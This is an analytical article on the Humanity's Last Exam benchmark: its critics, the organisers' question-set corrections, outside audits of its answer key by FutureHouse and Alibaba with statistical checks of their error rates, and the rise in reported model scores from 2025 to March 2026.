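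Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the idea of a final exam for humanity. According to The Decoder, he believes the essential human quality is the ability to evolve and take on previously unimaginable questions, which no fixed test can capture. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark's name, but it does not show that the scores are wrong.

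The AI specialist Niels Rogge objected to the exam's content, arguing that practical abilities are worth more than memorised obscure facts. His objection applies to the question about hummingbird tendons, but much less to the mathematics problems that make up two-fifths of the exam. Andrej Karpathy's doubts about academic benchmarks covered mathematics as well. He compared the results to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. He thought it would be more useful to test how well an AI system could do an intern's work.

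Kevin Zhou, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the exam, made a similar point to the *Times*. He saw "a big gulf" between taking an exam and working as a physicist, because research is much less structured. He said that even a model that could answer the questions might not be ready to help with research.

None of these critics argued that the exam would stay hard for long, and the organisers thought scores above 50% were plausible by the end of 2025. Hendrycks pointed to MATH, the set of competition problems he had released in 2021. The best model then scored less than 10% on it, and three years later models were scoring above 90%.

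## How the organisers corrected the question set after release

In the ten weeks after the release, the organisers reduced the public set from 3,000 questions to 2,500. They had expected to make corrections, because reviewers did not have to confirm answers that would take more than five minutes to check. In the January 2025 version of their preprint, Phan and colleagues promised a period of public feedback and regular updates.

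### The two reductions

| Date | Public questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | 3,000 | First release |
| Between 23 January and 3 April 2025 | 2,700 | 300 fewer |
| 3 April 2025 | 2,500 | 200 fewer, after corrections and some replacements |

Phan and colleagues give the figure of 2,700 on the exam's online leaderboard, as the result of the second round of human review. But the January set already had 3,000 questions after that review, so the organisers presumably removed 300 more in the following weeks. They explained the last reduction in a notice on 3 April, saying that they had removed faulty questions found by the public and questions that a web search could easily answer, and had replaced some of them from a reserve pool.

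The set shrank by 500 questions, but the organisers removed more than that because they replaced some from the reserve pool. If the pool supplied 100 questions, for example, they must have removed 600 of the original 3,000. They did not say how many replacements they made or how many questions each procedure removed.

The mix of questions also changed. In January, 80% were exact-match and 10% needed an image, compared with 76% and 14% in the final set. That implies exact-match questions fell from about 2,400 to 1,900, while multiple-choice questions stayed at about 600. Image questions seem to have increased from about 300 to 350, although the January percentages look heavily rounded. Because a larger share of the final set is multiple-choice, guessing would score slightly higher, at about 4.8% with five options per question, up from 4.0% in January.

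### Paying the public to find errors

After the exam's release, the organisers ran a "bug bounty", a scheme often used by software companies to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. It closed on 21 March 2025, so it lasted eight weeks at most. The organisers wanted reports of wrong official answers and serious mistakes in the wording of questions. They checked each report by hand, consulted the question's author where appropriate, and removed every correctly reported error.

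Consulting the question's author was sensible, since a reader who misses a condition may see an error where there is none. It also gave a say to someone with a reason to defend the answer, although the organisers made the decision.

A bounty for reporting errors probably works better in subjects where more people can check the answers. A mathematician can recheck a calculation at a desk, but few people can check how many tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports. If nobody reported an error in a question, the answer may be right, or nobody qualified may have checked it.

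### The test for searchable questions

The organisers had told contributors that a quick web search should not reveal the answer to a question. To enforce this, they gave the questions to AI models with and without web search. They used search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's search-based model, Sonar. If a model answered a question wrongly without search and correctly with it, they marked it as potentially searchable. A person then checked each marked question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online.

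The manual check was necessary because a model can also improve by luck. Suppose search is no help at all, and a model has the same chance p of answering correctly on each of two independent attempts. The chance that it fails without search and then succeeds with it is

(1 − p) × p

For p = 3%, this is about 2.9%, or roughly 79 false positives in 2,700 questions. For a model guessing among five options, it is 16%. Removing every marked question would therefore have discarded many sound ones, especially multiple-choice questions.

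The procedure could also miss searchable questions. It caught only those that the search models of early 2025 could answer, and only if a person agreed that the answer was easy to find. Many of the remaining questions may still be answerable with a longer search, since the rules allowed answers that appear in books and research papers.

### Two audits and a disagreement rate of 15.4%

To estimate the error rate, the organisers carried out two audits, each on a sample of 200 questions. The bounty could not provide a rate because nobody recorded which questions people had checked without finding an error. For the audits, the organisers recruited students from leading US universities to solve the questions in full, which the original reviewers had not had to do. When a student reported an error, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed.

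According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the first audit was meant to find common types of imprecise question, such as open-ended questions, those that relied on rounded numbers, and those from contributors whose submissions had a low acceptance rate. Rounding is a problem because two people can use the same method and get different answers. For example, multiplying two-thirds by 50 gives 33.5 if two-thirds is first rounded to 0.67, but 33.3 if only the result is rounded. A contributor's low acceptance rate is a reason to look more closely at their other questions, though it does not show that any particular question is wrong.

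The organisers then looked for similar problems elsewhere in the set, and removed or revised the affected questions by hand. They drew a new sample for the second audit. The first 200 questions had already been fully checked, so they would probably have looked better than the rest. After these corrections, the organisers estimated that the public set had an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, meaning the share of questions on which expert reviewers dispute the official answer.

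The 15.4% figure doesn't match a whole number of questions out of 200, since 30 would be 15.0% and 31 would be 15.5%. The organisers may have left a few questions out of the calculation. For example, 30 out of 195 is 15.4%.

If the sample was random, its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.154 × 0.846 / 200) ≈ 0.050

or five percentage points. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. On 2,500 questions, that means between about 260 and 510 disputed answers, with a central estimate of 385. Allowing for the fact that the sample was 8% of the whole set narrows the margin only slightly, to 4.8 points. To reduce it to two points, the auditors would have had to solve about 830 questions.

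The sample is also much too small to give reliable rates by subject. A random sample of 200 questions would include about 82 in mathematics but only 22 in biology and medicine and eight in engineering. A later review put the rate at about 18% for a group of biology, chemistry and health questions, well within the margin of error for the whole set.

The organisers published only the final rate, so it is hard to tell how much the corrections between the audits helped. Even with both rates, a modest improvement would be hard to detect, because the margin of error for the difference between two samples of this size is about seven points. A fall from 20% to 15.4%, for example, could be due to chance.

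Besides sampling, the students' judgements add uncertainty to the estimate. Students may have missed errors in specialised questions, which would make the estimate too low, because only errors that a student noticed reached the discussions with authors. They may also have objected to correct answers because they lacked some piece of knowledge. The *Nature* article mentions cases in which one reviewer found something the others had overlooked, such as a decades-old paper, that was essential to confirming an answer. The discussions with authors should have resolved many of these mistaken objections.

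The article calls the rate "in line with" those of other well-known benchmarks. The rate is more than twice the 6.49% that researchers estimated for MMLU, though HLE's questions are much harder to check. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since experts can dispute a correct answer.

### When the audits took place

The *Nature* article dates both audits "before release". If that means before 23 January 2025, the 15.4% rate of disputed answers predates the public search for errors, and the final set may have a lower rate. On 3,000 questions, 15.4% would mean 462 disputed answers. If the search had then removed 150 of them and the set had shrunk to 2,500 without replacements, the rate would have fallen to about 12.5%.

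The preprint suggests a different order, with the student audit coming after release. In January, Phan and colleagues described the two rounds of review at length, but did not include students solving questions in full as part of them. A later version describes the student audit under the heading "Post-Release", alongside the bounty and the search test. It gives the same account of the students and the discussions with authors, so it is almost certainly about the same work.

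"Release" in the article may therefore refer to the corrected set's release in April. This would fit the article's use of the 15.4% as an estimate for the public set, which it defines as 2,500 questions. It might also explain the first reduction, from 3,000 questions to 2,700, if the organisers made it after the first audit. However, the April notice does not list the audits among the reasons for the latest changes, which makes more sense if the audits were already over. They probably took place between January and April, but an earlier date is possible.

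In either case, correcting the sampled questions would have left most of the disputed answers in place. If the second audit covered the final set and the organisers fixed all of the 31 or so disputed questions it found, the other 2,300 questions would still contain about 354 disputed answers. The overall rate would be about 14%.

### Whether the scores changed

In the April notice, Phan and colleagues described the models' performance on the new version as "similar" to before, and said the same about the search test on its own. The final scores are all slightly lower than the January ones.

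| Model | January 2025, 3,000 questions | Final set, 2,500 questions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 2.7% | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 4.1% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0% | 4.6% | −0.4 |
| o1 | 9.1% | 8.0% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 9.4% | 8.5% | −0.9 |

"Similar" is a fair description, since the models stayed in the same order and no score changed by much more than a percentage point. But removing faulty questions should have raised the scores a little. If o1 had failed all 500 removed questions, its roughly 273 correct answers would have given it 10.9% on the remaining 2,500.

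Harder replacements cannot fully explain the fall either, because adding questions does not reduce the number o1 had already answered correctly, and that number fell to about 200. The search test may have removed some questions that o1 had got right. Facts that are easy to find online are also more likely to appear in a model's training text, so o1 may have known some answers that the models in the test had to look up.

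The change of judge may also have contributed, since the January preprint shows that GPT-4o, not o3-mini, marked the replies for the first scores. Separating the effect of the new questions from that of the new judge would require a run in which one judge marked the same replies on both sets.

### The private sets

The organisers kept some questions from the original collection private. Phan and colleagues say these match the public ones in quality and difficulty, so a much lower score on them would suggest that a model had been fitted to the public set.

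A small gap between a model's public and private scores could be due to chance. Suppose a model scores 40% on the 2,500 public questions, and the private set has 500. The margin of error is 1.9 points for the public score, 4.3 for the private score and about 4.7 for the difference between them. The model would have to score below about 35% on the private set for the gap to be clearly larger than chance could produce.

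Many researchers still wanted to contribute after the release, so the organisers reopened the submission website. They received thousands of late submissions, reviewed each one by hand, and formed a second private set from them for future evaluations. They judged the new questions to be similar to the originals in difficulty and quality.

That similarity matters because errors in the answer key can look like overfitting. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right when the official answer is correct, and none when it is wrong. If 15% of the public answers and 25% of the private ones are wrong, it will score 42.5% on the public set and 37.5% on the private set, even if it never trained on the public questions. The organisers reviewed the late submissions, but the published account does not mention the separate rounds of expert review that the original questions went through, or an audit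 like the one that produced the 15.4% figure.

By the autumn of 2026, nobody had published a check of the leaderboard's scores using the private questions, either. The leaderboard, which carried an update dated 17 September, still reported no results on the private set. In that update, Phan and colleagues announced that they had moved some harder held-out questions into HLE-Rolling, a regularly revised version of the exam, to replace easy ones. Unless the organisers add new questions of the same difficulty, the remaining private questions will be fewer and, on average, easier. A model fitted to the public questions could then score as well on these easier questions as on the public set.

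## Outside audits of the answer key, July 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, reported that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. After FutureHouse's report, they reviewed similar questions and arrived at about 18%. In February 2026 a team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, published a corrected version of the exam. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions had passed the team's checks unchanged.

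### What FutureHouse checked

FutureHouse noticed the errors while testing one of its agents on the exam. FutureHouse had an interest in the outcome, because wrong official answers can lower a good search agent's score. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, puts the sample at 321 questions. Crow, an agent that runs on FutureHouse's open-source search software PaperQA2, compared the official answers and explanations with published papers. Independent specialists also assessed the answers and explanations.

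Published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers (some 95 questions) and supported about 50%. FutureHouse called the other 20% "nuanced" because the verdict depended on interpretation. A contradicted answer may still be right, since the paper may be mistaken or describe slightly different conditions. But a direct contradiction is stronger evidence against an answer than a failure to find support for it.

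FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Both Crow and the human experts had to confirm an answer before the question could enter this set. (The organisers issued a refined set of their own in 2026, HLE-Diamond.)

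Scores on the Gold questions should be higher for two reasons. First, the answer key is cleaner. A model that scores 30% on all 321 questions, with no credit on the 29% whose answers were contradicted, would score about 42% on the rest. Second, the Gold set contains only answers that a literature-search agent could confirm. It leaves out sound questions whose answers are hard to find in papers, so it probably suits search agents better than the original questions did.

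### The margin of error

FutureHouse gave its result as 29 ± 3.7%, and described this as a 95% confidence interval. The usual formula gives a wider one for 321 questions:

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 321) ≈ 0.050

or five percentage points. A 95% margin of 3.7 points would require about 580 questions, far more than the audit covered. However, the figure matches one standard error on a sample of 150:

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 150) ≈ 0.037

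The specialists may therefore have reviewed about 150 questions, and FutureHouse may have left out the factor of 1.96. If this guess from the arithmetic is right, the 95% margin is 7.3 points, which gives a range of about 22% to 36%.

That range treats the 150 questions as a sample from a much larger pool. If the estimate is only for the 321 existing questions, the margin falls to about 5.3 points, because the sample includes nearly half of them. If the specialists checked all 321, there is no sampling error for this group, and the only uncertainty is in their judgements. Even the widest of these ranges stays above the organisers' 15.4%.

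### Three disputed answers

One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, element 118, which physicists make a few atoms at a time in particle accelerators. The question's author presumably chose 2002 because a Russian laboratory first made the element that year. A solver who considers only natural gases will answer radon and get no credit.

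FutureHouse disputed almost every part of the premise. Chemists have made only about five atoms of oganesson and have never measured its properties. Calculations predict that it would be a solid, and some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble. Published estimates of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. The atoms decay in about a thousandth of a second, so Earth had no oganesson for nearly all of 2002.

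A chemist who answered radon would not have misunderstood any chemistry, because the case for the official answer, oganesson, relies on a naming convention. The best defence of that answer is that oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table and that nothing can be rarer than a handful of atoms. FutureHouse called the question trivia, not doctoral-level research.

One pharmacy question is how long the contents of a single-dose ampule, a sealed glass container, remain usable after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, and the question's author cites the standards of the United States Pharmacopeia. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the same standards and concluded that the one-hour limit covers single-dose vials and that pharmacists must use an opened ampule immediately.

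FutureHouse said the confusion probably came from a presentation slide on the website of California's pharmacy board. It added that AI search tools often give the one-hour answer too. A wrong key therefore does not always lower a model's score, because a model with web access can find the same misleading slide and be marked correct for a wrong answer.

The third example is a question about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, "have been recorded feeding on". The official answer is nectar. FutureHouse found reports of nectar-feeding in related insects but not in snakeflies. A study of the stomach contents of insects in the wider group found aphids and some pollen but no nectar.

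The author's explanation relies partly on elimination. Three of the other options, two plants and an aphid, have names from New Zealand, where the author says no snakefly has ever been found. One reader objected that, according to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand about a century ago, though the insects did not survive. Elimination still leaves both fungus and nectar, and choosing between them requires the feeding records that FutureHouse could not find.

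### Why a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

FutureHouse blamed the incentives for these errors. A contributor could win a prize or co-authorship only with a question that the models failed. If the official answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly was marked as failing, and the question looked hard. This could happen without any cheating, because if a contributor made an honest mistake and each of six leading models gave a different answer from the contributor's, the website counted that as success.

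A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 5% of exact-match submissions have a wrong official answer, and 98% of those pass the filter, because the models rarely repeat the author's mistake. If a share q of the sound submissions also passes, the share of wrong answers among the questions that pass is

(0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × q)

For example, if 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong answers and q is 20%, 49 of those 50 pass, along with 190 of the 950 sound questions. The share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21% (49 of 239).

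| Share of sound questions that pass | Wrong answers among the questions that pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |

The organisers logged about 13,000 passes in 70,000 attempts. If every attempt had been a separate question, about 14% of the sound questions would have passed, and 26% of the passing questions would have had wrong answers. The 26% estimate is probably too high, because contributors could revise a sound question until it passed, so one sound question could account for several failed attempts. A question with a wrong answer would usually pass the first time. If half of the sound questions eventually passed, 9% of the passing questions would have wrong answers.

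On the same assumptions, the error rate would be 15.4% if 28% of sound questions passed the filter, and 29% if 13% passed. Both pass rates are believable, so filtering could produce either error rate from a modest rate of honest mistakes.

FutureHouse's audit did not test this explanation directly. People may simply make more mistakes when they write harder questions, regardless of how the questions are selected. To separate the two causes, someone would have to audit the submissions that models answered correctly and compare their error rate with that of the accepted questions. The 5% starting rate is also an assumption.

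Human review could have reduced the concentration of errors, but it was not thorough enough to remove most of them because reviewers could skip any check that would take more than five minutes.

Other test-makers also use models' failures to find possible errors in an answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Among 73 questions from three exams, it found two wrong keys, both in the same high-school exam. One had two sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions with very low scores were difficult, needed an image, or referred to another question that the model could not see.

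*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes another new test, whose organisers sent every question that no model had solved back to its author for another review. Earlier, they had let all contributors see one another's questions and solutions, and the discussions that followed exposed some major errors. In several cases an author had already found a mistake just by writing out the solution.

This kind of check would have been of little use for HLE at the start. All the models had failed every exact-match question, so a failure could mean either that the official answer was wrong or that the question was hard. The check became more useful once stronger models could solve many of the questions. If several of them independently reach the same answer and it differs from the official one, the question is worth rechecking.

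### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues replied to FutureHouse in a September 2025 revision of their preprint, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* repeats the reply with minor wording changes. They had run their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had proposed, and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. They added that even specialists in these fields often disagree, and cited a study in which physicians often disagreed on complex health topics.

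The organisers first objected to the number of reviewers behind FutureHouse's figure. They had used several reviewers for each question and given its author a chance to respond. If they had counted every question to which a single expert objected, their own rate would have risen from 18% to 25%, which they describe as close to FutureHouse's result and method. The remaining four-point gap could easily be due to chance, given the margin of error on FutureHouse's estimate.

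A rule that counts any objection can greatly overstate the number of errors. Suppose 15% of the answers are wrong, three reviewers spot all of these, and each reviewer also objects by mistake to 4% of the sound answers. At least one of the three will object to about 12% of the sound answers, and the total comes to

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.12 ≈ 0.25

But a rule that requires broad agreement can miss real errors. If only one of three reviewers knows the paper that refutes an answer, the other two may see nothing wrong with the answer.

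The organisers also argued that some questions come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders cannot easily confirm the answers from published work. They had wanted to test knowledge that is not readily available online. Their argument is a good reason not to count an answer as wrong merely because no paper supports it, but it is a weaker reply to the 29% figure, which covers answers that papers directly contradict. It also does not apply to the oganesson question, because nobody could answer that from laboratory experience with oganesson.

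The argument is also hard to reconcile with the exam's stated standard. The *Nature* article describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An answer that rests on one laboratory's unpublished results may be correct, but other experts cannot verify it easily.

Lastly, the organisers said that some multiple-choice questions were meant to be answered by choosing the most plausible option, but that some outside reviewers had instead looked for a source that supported an answer on its own. The snakefly question may be one of these, because nectar could be the best option even if there is little evidence for it. However, the question asks what people have recorded, not what is most likely. The instructions to the exam's own reviewers had also called for an "objectively correct, univocal answer".

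The figures measure different things:

| Rate | Questions | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | A sample of the whole public set | Answers in dispute after students solved the questions and discussed their objections with the authors and organisers |
| 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | Answers in dispute after several experts had reviewed them and the authors had replied |
| 25% | The same | Answers to which at least one expert objected |
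| 29% | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answers that published research directly contradicts, in FutureHouse's judgement |

The choice between 18% and 29% makes little difference to the exam's overall score. The gap is about 35 of the 321 questions, or 1.4% of the whole exam. If the same gap existed in every subject, it would affect about 275 questions.

### Rechecking the whole exam

Two audits in early 2026 covered the other subjects as well. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), by an independent researcher who relied heavily on AI models as judges, puts the error rate at 47% or more, and at 33% "overall". The English abstract on the same page gives 58% instead of 47%. The first phase selected questions based on where models failed, and such a selection would contain an unusually large share of wrong answers in the key. The inconsistent figures and the reliance on AI judges make the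 audit weak evidence for any particular rate.

Alibaba's work is much more thorough. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined each question's problem, official answer and explanation separately. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each part. Several AI models also attempted each question up to eight times, and the researchers compared the results with the official answer. Alibaba's own experts then decided whether the question could stay unchanged.

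In the second stage, two independent teams of specialists proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable. The teams had to preserve what each question was meant to test and change as little as possible. AI models generated further corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where the researchers thought they could settle the answers objectively.

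| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Zhai and colleagues kept a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, so these figures do not mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. Many of the uncertain questions needed expertise that the team did not have. In engineering, the humanities and the mixed "other" category, the team classed about three-quarters of the questions that failed the first stage as uncertain and almost none as clearly wrong. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which is not used in marking.

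Clear errors were more common in subjects where the reviewers could check the answers. Of the questions that failed the first stage, 36.8% in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine had invalid official answers. If these subjects had the same share of unchanged questions as the whole exam, about 27% of all mathematics answers and 28% of all biology and medicine answers would be invalid. The biology and medicine estimate is close to FutureHouse's 29%.

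Some of the errors are easy to confirm. One mathematics question asks for the dimension of a space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space, and the official formula failed even for small values of n. A standard result, the Euler sequence, gives the dimension as a difference between two simpler ones:

(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2

For n = 1, this gives 4 − 3 = 1, which is correct. In a medical question, the patient had complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The official answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The researchers changed the answer to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

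A computer science example is more debatable. It concerns speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models. A fast draft model proposes tokens, and the main model accepts each one with a probability equal to its own probability for that token divided by the draft model's, capped at 1. The question is what happens when both are the same model. In theory the two probabilities are always equal, so the main model accepts every token.

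The official answer was that the acceptance rate is slightly below 1, because chips use different routines for the two roles and round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, arguing that the question's author had confused a property of the hardware with a property of the method. But the rounding differences are real, and the author may have meant the textbook answer as a trap. If so, the correction turned a question about practical experience into one that most models could answer from a textbook.

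### How far the scores and rankings moved

The researchers reported scores for seven models before and after the corrections, using only text questions and averaging five runs on each. "Repaired" here means the problem or the official answer changed, not just the explanation.

| Model | All text questions, before and after | Repaired questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%, 48.2% | 19.0%, 48.9% |
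| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0%, 46.8% | 20.0%, 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%, 43.3% | 14.4%, 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0%, 38.8% | 14.2%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0%, 38.2% | 14.2%, 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9%, 36.4% | 7.9%, 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9%, 29.0% | 8.3%, 43.1% |

Scores on all text questions rose by 8 to 12 points, and scores on the repaired ones rose by 30 to 40. A few gains given in the paper's text differ from those in its results table by up to a point, and the identical starting scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking may be a copying error. Neither problem affects the overall pattern.

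The two sets of gains also indicate how many questions had errors that could affect the scores. If only the repaired questions changed, their share of the set equals the overall gain divided by the gain on those questions. For GPT-5.2 that is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, which is about 560 of the roughly 2,150 text questions. The figure is almost the same for four of the other six models. Some repairs only fixed garbled notation in the problem, so the share with wrong answers is lower.

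The corrections left the seven models in the same order on the full set, except that Claude Opus 4.5, which had tied with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, now leads it by 0.6 points. Some gaps narrowed, such as Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2, which fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. Alibaba's corrections show no sign of favouring its own model, Qwen, which gained slightly less than the average.

On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first, while Gemini fell from second to third. With about 560 questions, each corrected score has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the new order of the top five models may be largely due to chance.

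Grok, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 did better on the repaired questions than on the others, while Gemini did almost equally well on both. If repaired questions make up 26% of the set, Grok scored about 43% on them and 24% on the rest, DeepSeek about 47% and 31%, and GPT-5.2 about 52% and 40%.

FutureHouse's explanation predicts this difference. A question that models can easily answer should pass the filter only if its official answer is wrong, and models should do well on it once someone corrects that answer. The uncertain questions could also account for part of the difference, because they are all in the other group and some of them probably have wrong answers. But they cannot explain all of it for Grok. Even if Grok had gotten every uncertain question wrong, its score on the rest of that group would be only about 38%.

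The repair method could also have made the corrected questions look easier. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, one model proposed a corrected answer after reading earlier models' attempts, and another chose among the candidates or rejected them all. Zhai and colleagues say that human experts made the final decisions and did not treat agreement among models as proof. Still, if the experts tended to accept the models' suggestions, some repaired answers would match the answers models usually give, whether or not those answers were right. Other specialists could test this by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old or new answers.

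## The rise in scores, February 2025 to March 2026

While outside researchers were checking the answer key, AI developers kept announcing higher scores. In January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on the full exam, at 9.1%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The two scores are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.4 Pro, unlike o1, could search the web and run code while it answered. The best score without such tools by March 2026 was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

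### The record

A score depends heavily on how the tester ran the exam. A model with tools can look things up and calculate instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Some developers leave out the image questions, leaving 2,158 text questions. Some let several copies of a model work on the same question and combine their answers.

The table gives the main scores of the period. Developers reported these scores themselves, except for those marked "org.", which come from the exam's organisers. Most of the with-tools scores from August 2025 onwards come from *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which the video-calling company Zoom compiled from developers' reports and which includes a system of Zoom's own.

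| Date | Model (developer) | Full set, no tools | Full set, with tools | Text only, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Feb 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | – | 26.6% | – |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version (Google) | 18.8% | – | – |
| 5 Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated (Google) | 21.6%; 21.6% org. | – | – |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 25.4%; 24.5% org. | 38.6% | – |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | – | 44.4% | 50.7% |
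| 17 Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | – | 41.6% | – |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 25.3% org. | 35.2% | – |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 31.6% org. | 42.0% | – |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Heavy (Moonshot AI) | – | – | 51.0% |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37.5%; 38.3% org. | 45.8% | – |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | – | 50.0% | – |
| 29 Dec 2025 | Federated AI (Zoom) | – | 53.0% | 55.2% |
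| 27 Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | – | 50.2% | 51.8% |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 34.4% org. | 53.1% | – |
| 10 Feb 2026 | Meta-System (Poetiq) | – | 55.0% | – |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 48.4% | 53.4% | – |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 44.4% | 51.4% | – |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | – | 58.7% | – |

The dates show when each model was announced, and the organisers often tested it later. The organisers' scores for GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are less certain than the others. The scores appear on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard, but the model names come from AgentWiki, an online encyclopedia that is unreliable on other points. For example, according to AgentWiki, the exam forbids prompts that make models reason step by step, but the organisers themselves prompt models to give an explanation before the answer.

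### From Deep Research to GPT-5

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report, ten days after the exam's release. It ran on a version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports a score of 26.6% with browsing and Python code. The largest gains over o1 were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics.

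TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* called this a 183% improvement in less than two weeks. The figure matches a comparison with DeepSeek-R1's 9.4%:

(26.6 − 9.4) / 9.4 ≈ 1.83

But DeepSeek-R1 had answered only the text questions and had no tools. OpenAI's announcement also listed its own o3-mini at 13.0%, again on text questions without tools. The rise from that score would be 105%. Neither rise shows how much the models themselves had improved. Another search agent, Perplexity's Deep Research, scored 21.1% in mid-February.

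Scores without tools started lower. The chief technology officer of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported 18.8% in *Gemini 2.5*, the announcement of the company's new model, and called it the best result for any model without tools (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). The laboratory reported 21.6% for an updated version in June, and the organisers measured the same score.

Not every new model did well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 10.7%, according to the same Google comparison. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet at 7.8%, slightly below o1, which was several months older.

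GPT-5 took the lead on the organisers' board in August with 25.3%. The board ranks each model by how many others are clearly better, meaning that their margins of error lie entirely above its own. GPT-5's range was 23.6% to 27.0%, just above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which ended at 23.3%. Gemini shared second place with o3, which scored 20.3%, and a model that scored 19.2%. This ranking rule is stricter than a standard test of the difference between two scores, so some models that share a rank may really differ.

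GPT-5 scored 6.5 points higher than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out more than four months earlier. Scores with tools rose much faster. On 17 July, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* reported 41.6% for an agent that plans its own work and chooses its own tools, with one attempt at each question ("pass@1"). When OpenAI ran up to eight attempts at once and kept the answer in which the agent stated the highest confidence, the score rose to 44.4%. This is a fair way to use a model because it doesn't rely on the answer key, but it can cost up to eight times as much.

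GPT-5 Pro scored 42.0% in August using Python and web search. Stark Insider (2025) reproduces the chart's label, "search with blocklist". A blocklist stops the model from opening certain websites, such as those with the exam's answers.

### Grok 4 under different settings

xAI announced Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and its scores ranged from about 25% to 51%.

| Version and setting | Measured by | Score |
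|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, full set, no tools | Organisers | 24.5% |
| Grok 4, full set, no tools | xAI | 25.4% |
| Grok 4, full set, with tools | xAI | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy, full set, with tools | xAI | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy, text only, with tools | xAI | 50.7% |

xAI's first figure differs from the organisers' by less than a point, well within the margin of error. Tools then added 13.2 points. Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on the same problem, added another 5.8. Leaving out the image questions added 6.3 more, without any change to the model.

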